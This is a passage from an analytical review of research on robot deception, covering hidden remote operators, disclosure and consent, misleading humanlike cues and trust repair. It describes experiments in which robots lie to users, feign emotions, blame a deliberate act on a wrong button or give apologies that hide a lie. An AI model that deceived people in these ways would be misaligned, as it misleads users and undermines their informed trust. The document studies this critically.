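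If Maria's daughter bought such a robot, she would schedule the sessions, but Maria would be in the room with it, sometimes along with a visiting neighbour or nurse who never saw the terms of sale. Disclosure of a remote operator is useful only if it reaches everyone the operator can see, each time a session begins.

TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* quotes an assurance that the company does not sell owners' data and that owners can opt out of helping to improve NEO. But Børnich also describes privacy as a sliding scale, where the robot works better if its owner gives up more data. Even owners who fully understand this may share more than they would like, because they bought the robot to do chores.

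The Robot Report, a trade publication, suggests that 1X could instead sell NEO as a way for people to work remotely in homes, hotels and eldercare. Customers would then be hiring a worker who uses a robot body, and the product's description would include the operator. This would disclose the operator more thoroughly than a clause in the terms of sale, though 1X would still have to make clear when someone was in control.

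Other makers tell the public less. For *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026), the outlet Token Runner looked at ten videos from robot makers on 28 October 2026. The makers said that the robot was acting autonomously in three videos, gave partial information about how it was controlled in one, and gave none in five. Token Runner could not check the tenth, from 1X, because it had no captions. Viewers who assume that an unlabelled robot is acting alone may get a false idea of what it can do, though a missing label does not mean that someone was hiding an operator.

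People do seem to assume that a robot is autonomous. In *I Am the Robot* (Thunberg, Alissandrakis and colleagues, 2026), 11 people gave spoken instructions to a Pepper robot while an operator in another room moved it with a virtual reality headset. Ten of the 11 believed that Pepper was autonomous. The experimenters revealed the operator at the end, but they report no ratings of how users felt about it. Before starting, the ten operators rated themselves somewhat more comfortable with users finding out afterwards (4.4 out of 5) than with users not knowing (3.9).

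Telling users plainly that a person controls the robot may not convince them. In *Questioning Wizard of Oz* (2022), Nasir, Oppliger and colleagues had 29 adults play Connect 4 against a computer while a robot gave them advice. A person controlled the robot throughout. The robot told 11 players "I am being controlled by a human", told nine that it was fully autonomous and told the other nine nothing. Afterwards, of the 11 who had heard the truth, three rated the robot as human-controlled, three thought it was autonomous and five were unsure. Of the nine who had heard the lie, four rated it as human-controlled. The players seem to have judged the robot more by what they already thought about robots than by what it told them.

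Average trust did not differ significantly between these groups, but with about ten people in each, the experiment could have detected only a very large difference. Knowing about the operator may have changed how players behaved. In the second round, the robot gave second-best advice and every team was bound to lose. In the next round, players who knew about the operator followed the robot's suggestions less than players who had been told nothing. Nasir and colleagues report p = 0.05 for this difference, but their test statistic implies about 0.055, and they made many such comparisons.

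The robot later asked players to prove that they were human. They gave fuller answers when it had claimed to be autonomous than when it had admitted that a person was operating it (p = 0.039). If people also confide less once they know that someone is listening, telling them would protect their privacy but make the robot seem less successful as a companion.

### Does disclosure defeat its own purpose?

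Telling people the truth about a robot seems either to change how they respond to it, which removes the benefit of the deception, or to leave their response unchanged, which means the disclosure hasn't protected them.

Some deceptions stop working once the user knows the truth. Shim and Arkin's older participants could have taken little comfort from the robot's celebrations if they had known which ones were false, and "he will be home soon" would not settle Maria if the robot added that Steven was dead. But a hidden camera meant to detect falls works just as well when everybody knows about it. Disclosure defeats the camera's purpose only if it was meant to catch people unawares.

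Feigned feelings are a less clear case. In the video study by Winkle and colleagues, frankness about being a machine removed about a fifth of the extra goodwill that the robot gained by claiming feelings. It also removed more than a third of the extra responsibility that viewers would have given the robot for monitoring the patient. These are small differences between ratings of a video, but they suggest that frankness can reduce the risk while keeping some of the benefit.

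The Amsterdam experiments are less encouraging, since closeness fell along with trust in the 2023 experiment. Whether that matters depends on what purpose the closeness served. A robot reading tutor, for example, may need a child to feel at ease with it but not to regard it as a friend.

Disclosure can do harm, as an experiment with software bots found. In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (2019), Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues had people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player can gain by exploiting the other but both do better over time if they cooperate. Each person played with a human or a bot, and the experimenters either told them which it was or lied. The bots were better than humans at getting people to cooperate, but lost this advantage when people knew they were playing with a bot. Experience of a cooperative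 bot did not overcome this initial bias, so people trusted the bots less than they deserved. The bots had no bodies or faces, so the size of the effect may not carry over to home robots, but the result suggests that a fall in trust after disclosure does not always make trust more accurate.

The opposite worry is that telling users the truth has no effect. Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues (2025) argue in *Knowledge Isn't Power* that social robots trigger responses that people cannot easily suppress, even when they know what the robot is. In an experiment they describe, a robot pressed people to continue with a menial task, and nearly half obeyed even though they knew they could stop at any time. However, telling people that they may leave differs from warning them that the robot will try to make them stay, so the experiment does not show that such a warning would have failed.

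Berzuk and colleagues also cite the companion chatbot Replika. In 2023, its maker removed its ability to hold erotic conversations, and users were so distressed that the company posted information about suicide prevention. This evidence also comes from software rather than robots, but it suggests that attachment can be strong even when the companion is openly sold as an AI.

Disclosure can still protect people whose feelings it does not change. Someone who knows that a robot stores conversations may go on enjoying its company but stop mentioning bank details in front of it. Evaluations of a disclosure should therefore measure what people decide to do after hearing it, rather than whether they still like the robot. Most of the experiments measured feelings and beliefs, so they don't show whether disclosure changes these decisions.

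Repeating "I am only a robot" more often would probably add little. In the 2020 experiment, one group of children heard about Nao's limits 14 times in about 12 minutes, far more often than a companion robot could tactfully mention them. These children still rated Nao 6.0 on a nine-point scale from human to machine, closer to the middle than to the machine end. Children who heard no reminders rated it 5.0.

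A reminder could help people more if the robot gave it just before they made a decision and included information relevant to that decision. When Maria's neighbour begins to confide in the robot, "I record what people tell me" is more useful than "I have no feelings". Researchers could compare the two reminders by having a robot give one of them, then ask a personal question, and measuring how much people reveal.

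### Agreeing beforehand and explaining afterwards

If revealing a deception at the time would spoil it, the robot's user might agree to it in advance or hear about it later. Berzuk and colleagues examine what valid agreement would require. Informed consent is a standard from medicine and research, where ordinary people need an expert to explain what they are accepting. They must also understand the explanation. A patient who agrees to a "tissue removal", for example, may not realise that the surgeon will take out a whole organ.

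Contracts for robots rarely come close to this standard. Berzuk and colleagues consider parents who want a Nao robot to help a child with autism. Parents who see the robot as a necessity may feel obliged to accept the company's take-it-or-leave-it terms. Maria's daughter is in a similar position, since she has no other help in the evenings. The child with autism may also tell the robot secrets without understanding that other people can hear them.

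Consent can also go out of date. Berzuk and colleagues draw on DiPaola and Calo's argument that a product's design can create vulnerability, which is therefore not a fixed property of certain people. A buyer may be wary of the robot when signing the terms and attached to it a year later. The agreement should therefore come up for renewal, and someone other than the robot should ask whether the buyer still consents.

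Berzuk and colleagues think that some mismatch between a social robot's appearance and its real abilities is unavoidable. To protect informed consent, they advise designers to be as open about the mismatch as they can, and to confine it to matters with little bearing on the decision to use the robot. The second suggestion is more useful. A person can still give informed consent to medication reminders from a robot that smiles, but not if they wrongly believe it can recognise a stroke.

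Experimenters have long had to get consent to a deception without giving it away. One solution is to ask volunteers to agree that a study may mislead them, without saying how, and to explain everything afterwards. Under the American Psychological Association's ethics code, researchers must explain a deception as early as is feasible and let participants withdraw their data. The code also forbids deceiving people about studies that researchers can reasonably expect to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress.

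Van Straten and colleagues followed this pattern. An ethics board approved the experiment, and parents and children gave consent. After all the children had taken part, the experimenter explained to each class that Nao did not act on its own, showed them the kind of program that ran it, and gave everyone the facts that only half had heard before.

A similar agreement for a home robot might state that the robot will sometimes say comforting things that are untrue. One weakness is that a research session ends within the hour, but a companion robot may stay for years, so there is no obvious time to explain what was untrue. The agreement would have to set one, such as a monthly conversation in which a carer goes through what the robot has said.

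General consent to deception also casts doubt on the robot's true statements. If a user knows that one of the robot's fifty daily statements is a lie, but not which one, they have some reason to doubt all fifty, including the reminder to take a pill. The agreement could limit this doubt by naming subjects on which the robot will never deceive, such as medicines, money, recording and who is operating it. It could also give examples of the lies it permits, because people can hardly judge a deception from the word "comforting" alone.

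Explaining a deception afterwards has its own drawbacks. Nasir and colleagues cite a 2017 experiment by Tozadore and others in which children thought a robot less intelligent after learning that a person had been controlling it. Their new view seems more accurate, since the intelligence was the operator's. Most of the whack-a-mole players, however, were still willing to play again after learning that their referee had lied, so an explanation need not drive people away.

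Explaining a deception afterwards cannot undo a disclosure the user has already made. If a child has told Nao a secret, learning that an adult was listening only adds embarrassment. A later explanation is therefore a reasonable safeguard for a harmless bluff or a white lie, but a poor one for hidden recording or a hidden operator.

### A user who cannot remember

All of this assumes that the user remembers what the robot or its provider said. Suppose Maria retains a new fact for about ten minutes. If the robot told her about its camera once an hour, she would be uninformed for the other fifty minutes. To keep her informed through a 14-hour day, it would have to tell her 84 times, and each time she might be upset as if hearing it for the first time.

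Maria's daughter should receive the information in her place, but this protects Maria only to the extent that her daughter acts in her interests, and the daughter may be the one who wanted the camera. A statement Maria made while she could still discuss such things would carry more authority, especially if it was specific. "I don't mind a camera in the kitchen, but never in the bathroom" would help her family more than general permission to use a robot. But few people will have foreseen that an operator in another city might control the robot while it folds their laundry.

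Maria can still react to what she hears. Before an operator takes control, the robot could tell her that a person called Anna would like to come in and help with the dishes. Maria will not remember agreeing, but she can say no, and Anna can then stay out. If her family disregard her refusal because she will soon forget it, the announcement gives her no real choice.

If a practice is acceptable only because the user knows about it, telling someone who forgets within minutes does not justify it. For example, a healthy adult could allow remote operation in the bedroom and remember to close the door. Maria would forget what she had been told, so the robot should not use remote operation with her at all.

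The fall camera is a harder case because Maria may sincerely object to it at noon, accept it at two and object again at four. Her family could look for a sensor that detects falls without recording images. If none works well enough, they have to decide whether her safety outweighs an objection she keeps raising when people tell her about the camera.

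## Appearance and behaviour that keep expectations accurate

Maria may forget a spoken warning about the fall-detection camera, but she can see a cover over the lens whenever she looks at the robot. Designers can use a robot's appearance and behaviour to give this kind of information to visitors as well as the owner. Appearance and behaviour can also mislead people, often without the robot saying anything untrue.

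### Misleading people without a false statement

A robot's shape, voice, displays of emotion and movements suggest what kind of thing it is. *Social Robots for People Living with Dementia* gives many examples. One person felt the hard body of a robot cat and decided it was injured. Others thought a switched-off robot was sick and an unresponsive robot dog was dead. When a baby-like robot called Hiro cried, a woman with severe dementia tried to undress it, apparently to check its nappy. People who spoke through a remotely operated robot, Telenoid, often used a voice changer to sound more like a child. In another study, carers said most residents knew a robot pet was not a real animal but often came to believe it was real once it moved.

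Healthy adults rarely make these mistakes, but they can make less obvious ones. They may assume that a robot with eyes sees only what it faces, or that one with a fluent voice understands what it hears.

What people hear about a robot, as well as its design, can create such beliefs. *Friendly or hostile?*, Science of Intelligence's summary of two experiments on robot faces, reports that people began to see mental states and emotions in an unchanged face after hearing that the robot behaved helpfully or harmfully. Advertising a robot as caring may therefore lead buyers to see kindness in a face designed to look blank.

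### A robot that looks away but keeps recording

Dishonest anthropomorphism is the use of humanlike looks or behaviour that leads people to false conclusions about a machine. In *Robot Eyes Wide Shut* (2019), Brenda Leong and Evan Selinger sorted it into types by the harms each can cause. They built on the principle of honest anthropomorphism in *Averting Robot Eyes* (Kaminski, Rueben and colleagues, 2017), an essay on technical ways to make home robots respect privacy. *Block that metaphor* (2018), a column about a draft of Leong and Selinger's paper, describes a household robot as "a projection of its manufacturer into our personal space". On this view, the manufacturer is responsible when a robot's manner misleads someone.

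Suppose Maria's daughter begins to change her clothes and the care robot turns its head away, as in an example Danaher takes from Kaminski and colleagues. A person who turned away would not be watching, so she reasonably assumes the robot isn't either and carries on. She is mistaken if the robot's camera is in its chest and still recording.

People seem to read a robot's gaze about as well as a person's. In *Nonverbal Leakage in Robots* (2009), Mutlu, Yamaoka and colleagues asked 12 volunteers to say which of 14 objects a robot or a person had glanced at. The volunteers were right 32% of the time with a stylised robot, 40% with a highly humanlike one and 37.5% with the person. Random guessing would be right 7% of the time. The differences between the three were not statistically significant, but 12 people are too few to show that they are equally readable.

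Designers can put the robot's only camera behind its eyes, so that its gaze shows where the camera is pointing, or they can add a separate signal such as a shutter or a recording light. Each approach has weaknesses.

| Remedy | What it tells people | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Camera behind the eyes | The robot sees where it looks | A wide lens also captures people off to the side |
| Shutter over the lens | The camera cannot see while the shutter is closed | The microphone still works, and the robot may need the camera to move around |
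| Recording light | The camera is recording now | Software may leave the light off, or visitors may not know what it means |

A light that shares the camera's power supply is harder to bypass than one that software controls. The owner should not be able to switch the light off either, because the owner may be the one deceiving people. Most readers of Rosero's story about secret filming concluded that the owner was. But if the robot uses its camera whenever it moves, the light will be on all day and people will stop noticing it. People would learn more from separate signals for steering, saving video and sending it to a remote operator.

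Maria may not know what a red light means. A lid that closes over the robot's eyes might be easier for her to understand, because she has always known what closed eyes mean. The lid would be an honest use of a humanlike feature, as long as the robot had no other camera. Designers could test it by asking people with dementia and visitors new to the robot whether the robot can see them at that moment, then comparing their answers with what the camera captures.

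### Which cues mislead people with dementia?

*Social Robots for People Living with Dementia* reviews 26 studies in which 558 people with dementia interacted with 21 different robots, most of them shaped like animals. It sorts the robots' design cues into four types.

| Type of cue | Examples | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of a living body | Breathing movements, a heartbeat, blinking | Deceives |
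| Signs of social intentions | Rolling over to invite a tickle, asking how someone feels | Deceives |
| Likeness to a familiar being | Purring, a seal's flippers, childlike gestures | Deceives |
| Signs of a machine | Clumsy movements, plastic surfaces, a toy-like body | Breaks the illusion |

The review does not identify which cues deceive. A robot cat combines fur, purring and head movements, so a study of people's reactions to the whole cat can't isolate the effect of the purr. The same cue may also have opposite effects. The robot cat's hard body should have revealed that it was a machine, but someone who already believed the cat was real thought the hardness was an injury.

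Staff may have created some of the false beliefs themselves. Only seven of the 26 studies described how staff or researchers first introduced the robot. In four they called it a robot, in two they left its nature open, and in one they treated it as a human baby. Thirteen studies reported what helpers said during the sessions, and in five of these the helpers encouraged the illusion. One helper told a patient that Paro, the robot seal, seemed to like him.

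A person can also treat a robot as alive without believing that it is. One patient pitied a robot cat for its two broken legs, then added, "Good job it's not real!" Another thought a robot cat was real on some days and a machine on others. Researchers relied mostly on carers' and observers' accounts of such reactions, and rarely on what patients said they believed.

The review suggests that people form false beliefs about a robot when slower reasoning doesn't correct their quick, automatic impression that it is alive. Dementia can weaken that reasoning. If this is right, a label reading "robot" would do little to help Maria, because she would have to read it and reason from it. A body that never looks alive might prevent the impression from forming. The review therefore proposes that designers deliberately keep some machine-like features.

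That safeguard might make the robot less comforting, since the illusion of life may be part of what soothes people. The studies provide little evidence of how much comfort would be lost. Most reported benefits such as better mood or less loneliness, but only nine measured the changes numerically, and few were statistically significant.

Designers could start with the cues that cause distress. Some people heard a robot cat's meow as a request, asked about feeding it or letting it out, and became upset when they could not give it what it seemed to need. Removing the meow but keeping the purr might prevent this distress while preserving most of the comfort. To test this, researchers could give patients the same robot cat with its meow, purr and breathing switched on or off separately, and introduce it in the same words each time. They could count how often people tried to feed the cat and ask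 them what they thought it was.

### Keeping displays of emotion faint

*Designing Ethical Social Robots*, a 2020 field study by van Maris and colleagues, tested a robot whose displays of emotion were deliberately slight. Over four weeks, 14 people aged 61 to 90 in two retirement villages each had eight short lessons from the humanoid robot Pepper about the wonders of the ancient and modern worlds. Ten had four lessons with an emotional version and four with a neutral one, in varying order, while the other four people had only the neutral version. The emotional version spoke faster and at a higher pitch, lifted its chin and made larger arm movements to seem happy, and did the reverse to seem sad.

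Neither trust in the robot nor attachment to it differed significantly between the two versions. With only ten people, the study could have missed anything but a large difference, so it provides no evidence that faint emotion harms trust but cannot rule this out. It also offers little evidence about stronger displays of emotion, such as a robot telling its owner that it loves her.

After the lessons, the experimenters explained what they meant by emotional deception and asked participants whether Pepper had deceived them in this way. Three of the 14 (21%) said it had. All three had met the emotional version, and two were highly attached to Pepper and one was moderately attached. They all found the deception acceptable because the robot would otherwise have seemed too machine-like to be pleasant company. Most of the others said they saw Pepper as a machine or a tool.

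This pattern could mean that a robot's emotions most strongly affect the people who become attached to it, but the sample is very small. Nine of the 14 had medium or high attachment, so if attachment made no difference, all three would still come from that group about 23% of the time. The three would include both of the highly attached people only about 3% of the time, but this pattern is easy to pick out after the fact. The answers also don't show who was deceived, since anyone who still believed in Pepper's feelings would presumably have answered no.

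The two highly attached people gave Pepper an average of 3.75 out of 5 for trust, compared with 2.75 among the five people with low attachment. Van Maris and colleagues report this difference as significant, but their test has more degrees of freedom than a sample of 14 people allows. They seem to have counted each of the ten people who met both versions as two people, which overstates the certainty of the result. If the link is real, it would be worth studying the most attached users separately, because an average over all users could hide their overtrust. The sample may also have been poorly suited to finding strong attachment, as 13 of the participants had a partner and said they were not lonely.

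### Expressive robots that make mistakes

*Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior* (Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science Robotics* in July, compared an expressive Pepper robot with one that stayed still. It found no sign that a warm, lively manner built up enough goodwill to offset the robot's mistakes.

In Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes*, fifty men each spent about two and a half hours in the laboratory with one of the two versions of Pepper, which a hidden operator controlled. The expressive version made eye contact, gestured, nodded and said "uh-huh" while listening. Participants chatted with the robot, chose an item to help them survive on a desert island, and ranked five paintings. Pepper argued for a different survival item and commented on their ranking, and they could then change their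 minds. It behaved well in the first two rounds, but in the third it interrupted people, made irrelevant remarks and gave illogical reasons for its choices.

These errors reduced both trust and the robot's influence on decisions, whether or not it was expressive. Pepper's influence score fell from 0.25 to 0.10, according to humanoid.guide's *Pepper robot trust study finds social gestures can backfire*.

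The evidence that expressiveness did extra harm comes from exploratory analyses, so a further study needs to confirm it. When the expressive robot made errors, activity rose in two regions at the front of the brain, one that tracks uncertainty and broken expectations and one that helps people work out what others intend. Closer coordination between these regions predicted higher levels of oxytocin, a hormone best known for its role in bonding. Higher oxytocin predicted lower trust, which predicted less influence. The researchers did not find this chain with the motionless robot. They suggest that people treated the expressive robot's errors as bad manners and the motionless robot's as technical faults.

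The brain activity fits that explanation, but it could also reflect the extra effort of following an awkward conversation. The errors also always came last, when people may have been tired. The researchers checked the hormone pattern further, including with a test that varied the order. The results went in the expected direction but gave the pattern only slight support.

Accounts of the study disagree about whether people lost more trust in the expressive robot. George Mason University's *When a robot breaks your trust, your brain knows it* says that trust fell faster and more dramatically with the expressive version. But *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary* (Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues, 2026), written by four of the researchers, says that errors damaged trust whether or not the robot was expressive, and that expressiveness changed how people's brains handled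 the errors. The safest conclusion is that expressiveness did not protect trust and may have made errors more damaging.

These were errors, not lies, and the participants were all young men who met one model of robot. People might react differently to a robot caught deceiving them, especially if they think somebody programmed it to. But the result undermines the idea that designers can use charm to protect people's trust in a robot. Charm can also encourage people to rely on a robot more than they should, as Winkle's video study suggested.

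First impressions may matter too. Topoglu's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Multimodal neurocognitive and neurohormonal assessment of human behavior during naturalistic human-robot interactions*, describes an experiment in which people worked with a robot on four consecutive days. Those who began with an error-prone robot reported more rapport when they switched to a reliable one. This suggests that early errors need not spoil the relationship. A company could let new owners see what a robot gets wrong in its first week, before it shows much warmth. Researchers would still need to test whether this makes trust more accurate, since rapport is not the same as trust.

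### Signals that give a lie away

Another proposal is to let the robot lie but have its behaviour betray the lie. A leakage cue is a seemingly unintended signal that lets a person notice that the robot is deceiving. The idea comes from research on human liars, who may show nervousness, guilt or mental strain that they are trying to hide. In *RoboLeaks*, Esposito and colleagues propose to program such signs into a robot, and set out an experiment to test them:

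1. A student first gets used to the robot's neutral behaviour, so that a change will stand out.
2. The student plays Mastermind, a code-breaking game, and makes a poor guess.
3. The robot praises the guess anyway, to keep the student motivated.
4. As it speaks, it widens its eyes as if afraid and blinks 50% more often. It raises its pitch by 10 to 15 hertz on some words, repeats others, and pauses for up to half a second with an "uh" or a "well".
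5. The student senses that something is wrong and, if the cue works, takes the praise less seriously.

A second group would hear the same false praise in a calm voice, and a third would get honest feedback. The plan includes measuring trust with the MDMT questionnaire. Esposito and colleagues predict that trust will be highest with the honest robot, lower with the one that gives away its lies and lowest with the one that lies calmly. *RoboLeaks* reports no results.

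The closest experiment, by Mutlu and colleagues, tested whether people can use a robot's apparently accidental signals. Twenty-six students played a guessing game in which a robot secretly chose one of 14 objects and they asked it yes-or-no questions to identify the object. In half the rounds, the robot glanced at its chosen object twice, for 400 milliseconds, before answering. In those rounds, students needed fewer questions (p = 0.04) and less time (p = 0.02). The time difference was statistically significant with the humanlike robot but not with the stylised one. However, Mutlu and colleagues report no direct test comparing the two robots, so this does not establish that their effects differed. Students who said they had noticed the glances did no better than the others.

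The glances therefore seem to have helped people without their realising it. But the robot answered every question truthfully, and the glances revealed its choice in a game, so the experiment did not test whether people can detect a lie. It also did not measure how the glances affected trust in the robot.

Leakage cues may be hard to interpret even if people notice them. *RoboLeaks* cites work by Timothy Levine that found that only raised pitch and wider pupils were particularly reliable signs of human lying, and notes that results for individual cues are often hard to replicate. Programmers could make a robot more consistent than a person by adding the cue to every lie, but the robot might also stumble for other reasons. Suppose again that one of its fifty daily statements is a lie, and it stumbles over that lie and 5% of its true statements. It would stumble about 3.45 times a day on average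 (1 + 49 × 0.05), and only 29% of those stumbles would mark a lie. Maria's daughter might doubt a correct report about the pills because of an ordinary speech fault, or she might treat every stumble as a fault and miss the lie.

Staged nervousness is itself deceptive. It correctly warns the student that the praise may be false, but it also suggests that the robot is uneasy about lying, when the robot feels nothing. In Danaher's terms, the designers would be using superficial state deception to expose a lie. They hope that the cues will also make the robot seem more human, which depends on people believing, at least partly, that the unease is real.

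This complicates the prediction about trust. If people trust the leaking robot more than the smooth liar, they may have recognised that they can catch its lies, which would be a good reason. Or they may think that a robot that looks guilty has a conscience, which would be overtrust. Comparing the three planned groups can't separate these explanations. A fourth group could see the same nervous behaviour during honest praise. If that group trusted the robot just as much, the cause would probably be its apparent humanity rather than any help in spotting lies.

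Esposito and colleagues suggest that in therapy, leakage cues could give patients "subconscious signals" that a robot is only trying to comfort them. But a signal that people do not consciously notice gives them no chance to object or ask for the truth. For a game, a coloured light meaning "I may be bluffing" would be simpler and would not feign feelings. The light would not work for the answer about Steven, because the lie would no longer comfort Maria if she understood the light, and otherwise only her family would be warned.

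## Apologies and explanations after a robot's deception is discovered

Suppose Maria's daughter overhears the robot telling her mother that Steven will be home soon. She then looks through its settings and finds a month of stored video. Most research on trust repair is about which replies from a robot restore trust. A reply that hides what happened might restore the daughter's trust best, so designers also need to ask whether she would have good reason to trust the robot again.

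### Four repairs and two kinds of failure

Esterwood and Robert, in *A Literature Review of Trust Repair in HRI* (2022), describe four common ways to repair trust. An apology expresses remorse and admits guilt, at least implicitly. A denial rejects the blame and points to another cause. An explanation gives the reasons for what happened, and a promise states good intentions for the future. The middle column below gives their examples for a robot that has made a mistake.

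| Repair | After a mistake | After the lie about Steven |
|---|---|---|
| Apology | "I'm sorry I did that" | "I'm sorry I told your mother he was coming" |
| Denial | "I didn't mess up" | "I never said that" |
| Explanation | "My sensors were not calibrated" | "My program gives that answer when she is upset" |
| Promise | "I'll do this correctly next time" | "I won't tell her that again" |

A mistake is a failure of competence, in which a robot performs worse than people expected. A breach of integrity, such as breaking a promise, violates their expectations of its honesty or ethical conduct. *Would You Trust Me Now?* (Mélot-Chesnel and De Graaf, 2025), a laboratory study, found that failures of competence affected performance trust, while breaches of integrity did more damage to moral trust.

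Esterwood and Robert also describe breaches of benevolence, in which a robot shows ill will or works against the person it is supposed to serve. A kind lie to Maria breaches integrity without ill will, but filming her for the company's use comes close to a breach of benevolence. When they wrote, no experiment on trust repair by robots had explicitly examined breaches of benevolence. Drawing on theoretical work, Rosero and colleagues warn that discovering a hidden ability may damage a relationship beyond repair.

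Most experiments on trust repair involve errors, and their results may not carry over to lies. After an error, people can watch the robot do the job again to see whether it has improved, but after a lie they may have to rely on the robot's own statements, which they now doubt.

People also infer more about a robot's honesty from one lie than about its skill from one mistake. Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati, in *I Don't Believe You* (2019), illustrate this with a mathematician, whose reputation survives an arithmetic error, and a student, whom people remember for cheating once. They describe a 2004 experiment by Kim and colleagues in which volunteers judged an accountant accused of filing a false tax return. The volunteers trusted the accountant more after an apology than after a denial if the accusation was ignorance of the tax code, but more after a denial if it was deliberate misfiling.

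### Repairs after ordinary errors

Attempts to repair trust often fail even when a robot has made an error rather than deceived someone. In Esterwood and Robert's review of 22 studies, apologies restored trust in three studies, made no difference in two and damaged it in one. Explanations restored trust in one study and failed in five, while denials and promises each had one success and one failure. The studies differed in how serious the failure was and how soon the robot responded, which may explain some of the disagreement.

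Esterwood and Robert later pooled 22 studies, with 3,763 participants, that compared attempts to repair trust with no attempt. Hindi (2025) reports in *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* that apologies and explanations worked best, but that Esterwood called the overall effect "so small that it's not practically meaningful". Comparing with no attempt matters because trust may recover by itself. In *Trust regulation in Social Robotics*, trust rose after the robot tried to repair it (p = 0.01), but the study compared people's scores with their own earlier ones, so the passage of time could explain some of the rise.

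Trust is harder to repair after repeated failures. In an experiment by Esterwood and Robert, described by the University of Michigan's School of Information, 240 people worked with a robot that made three mistakes, and no repair strategy fully restored its trustworthiness. *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023), Esterwood's summary of this research, adds that apologies, explanations and promises ended up about equally effective, while denials consistently did worst. However, in *Robot Broken Promise?* (2023), a robot that promised to do better and then failed again lost more trust than one that had only apologised. If a robot lied every evening, its owner could discover many lies at once, and the robot would already have broken any promise it made after the first lie.

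Work from 2025 and 2026 has tried to make repairs more expressive or more practical, though still mostly after errors rather than deception. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) tested apologies delivered with facial expressions and sounds after a scripted failure. People felt better about the interaction, but the apologies only partly restored their belief that the robot was reliable. After one failure, 90% were willing to try again, compared with 63% after two. The apologies worked less well when the robot had been giving information than when it had been delivering something. This suggests they may work less well for a robot like Maria's, which lies when answering questions.

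*Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026), which also concerns errors, cites evidence that specific explanations work better than general acknowledgements of failure, and that people trust a robot more when it tries to fix the problem, even imperfectly, than when it does nothing. In *When Robots Say No* (2025), which concerns refusals, the robot explains itself during the breach of trust instead of afterwards. *Toward Study on the Effects of Robot's Humorous Apology on Human's Trust* (2026) sets out an online experiment comparing a humorous apology with a plain one after a robot makes an error in sorting boxes. A humorous apology may suit a sorting error, but Maria's daughter would probably take it as a further insult after discovering the deception.

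*A Robot Should Compensate for Its Mistakes* (2025) is more relevant to deception because it included moral violations as well as poor performance. In the online experiment, a robot repeatedly broke trust and then apologised, denied doing so, explained, offered compensation or stayed silent. Moral violations reduced moral trust and people's willingness to work with the robot again more than poor performance did. Compensation was the most effective response overall.

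### A false warning about police

Few experiments have tested what a robot should say after a deliberate lie. The best known is *Lying About Lying* (2023), in which Kantwon Rogers, Reiden Webber and Ayanna Howard ran a driving simulation with 341 people online and 20 in person. It went as follows:

1. Participants rated their trust in the robot.
2. They read that they were rushing a friend to hospital, and that the friend would die if they took too long.
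3. As they set off, a robotic assistant said it had detected police ahead and advised them to stay under the speed limit of 20 miles per hour.
4. On arrival, they learned that there had been no police, and the story had them ask the robot why it had given false information.
5. The robot gave one of five replies, and they rated their trust again.

| Type of reply | What the robot said | Admits the lie? |
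|---|---|---|
| Basic apology | "I am sorry that I deceived you." | Yes |
| Emotional apology | That it was sorry "from the bottom of my heart", with a plea for forgiveness for deceiving them | Yes |
| Explanatory apology | That it was sorry, had expected them to drive recklessly because they were upset, and had judged a lie the best way to slow them down | Yes |
| Apology without admission | "I am sorry." | No |
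| No apology | "You have arrived at your destination." | No |

The robot's lie about police changed how people drove. Esposito and colleagues report that 45% of the in-person drivers and 31% of the online drivers complied with the robot's advice, compared with 11% in a drive without a robot. They describe the 11% as the share who exceeded the speed limit, but it makes sense only as the share who kept to it, because otherwise the warning would have made people far more likely to speed. Those who complied in person often said that the robot knew more about the situation than they did.

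Trust fell after all five replies, both online and in person. Rogers and colleagues concluded that an apology that does not acknowledge deliberate deception limits the damage best. Esposito and colleagues seem to report the reverse, writing that this apology left trust significantly lower than the other four replies did, but their results table lists the change in trust as significantly lower. Since trust fell in every group, a lower change means a smaller loss, which agrees with the original paper.

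The basic apology adds only four words to the apology without admission, "that I deceived you". People who heard them learned that the false warning was deliberate, while those who heard only "I am sorry" could suppose that a sensor had failed, much as the rock-paper-scissors players took a false announcement for a mistake. The higher trust after the shorter apology depended on people knowing less about what the robot had done, so it was less well calibrated.

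The most effective reply acknowledged that something had gone wrong without revealing what. The robot that only announced the participants' arrival did not admit the lie either, but it lost more trust. Its reply ignored a direct question, which may have seemed evasive.

A company that tested these replies and kept the one with the highest trust score would therefore choose the least informative apology, even if it did not mean to deceive anyone. To keep the apology honest, designers have to decide what the robot will admit before they test how to word it.

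Georgia Tech, where the researchers worked, reported that the explanatory apology did best among the three that admitted the lie. This result is encouraging for honest design but tentative, because Esposito and colleagues report a significant difference only for the apology without admission. If participants were split evenly, about 68 people online and four in the laboratory received each reply, and four is too few to compare the replies there. The drivers were also reacting to text about an imaginary friend. They had finished driving before the robot apologised, so their speeds do not show whether an apology affects what people do next. A second drive with another police warning, sometimes true and sometimes false, would test that.

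### Blaming the wrong button

Four years earlier, Sebo and colleagues had similarly found that a robot could benefit from hiding a deliberate act. Their 82 participants, with an average age of about 21, played ten rounds of a shooting game against Echo, a small humanoid robot. Before the third round, Echo promised not to use a power that would freeze the player's spaceship for 15 seconds, but then used it anyway. With half the players, Echo exclaimed that it had hit the wrong button, and with the other half it celebrated. After the round, it either apologised or denied having used the power.

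In the next round, players could freeze Echo's ship in return, which earned them 58 points on average, or take a different power, which earned them 90. Taking revenge on Echo therefore usually meant giving up points.

| What Echo said | Players who froze it at the first chance |
|---|---|
| Called it a mistake, then apologised | 14.3% |
| Called it a mistake, then denied it | 28.6% |
| Celebrated, then apologised | 30.0% |
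| Celebrated, then denied it | 60.0% |

Players' later choices did not differ significantly between those who heard Echo call the act a mistake and those who saw it celebrate, so the anger seems to have passed quickly. In a questionnaire after the game, players rated their trust in Echo at an average of 3.54 out of 7 when it had called the act a mistake and apologised, and 2.88 when it had celebrated and then apologised. Players who saw it celebrate and then apologise were also the most certain that it had lied to them (6.50 out of 7). Those who saw it celebrate and then deny everything were less certain (5.05), although it had told them an additional lie.

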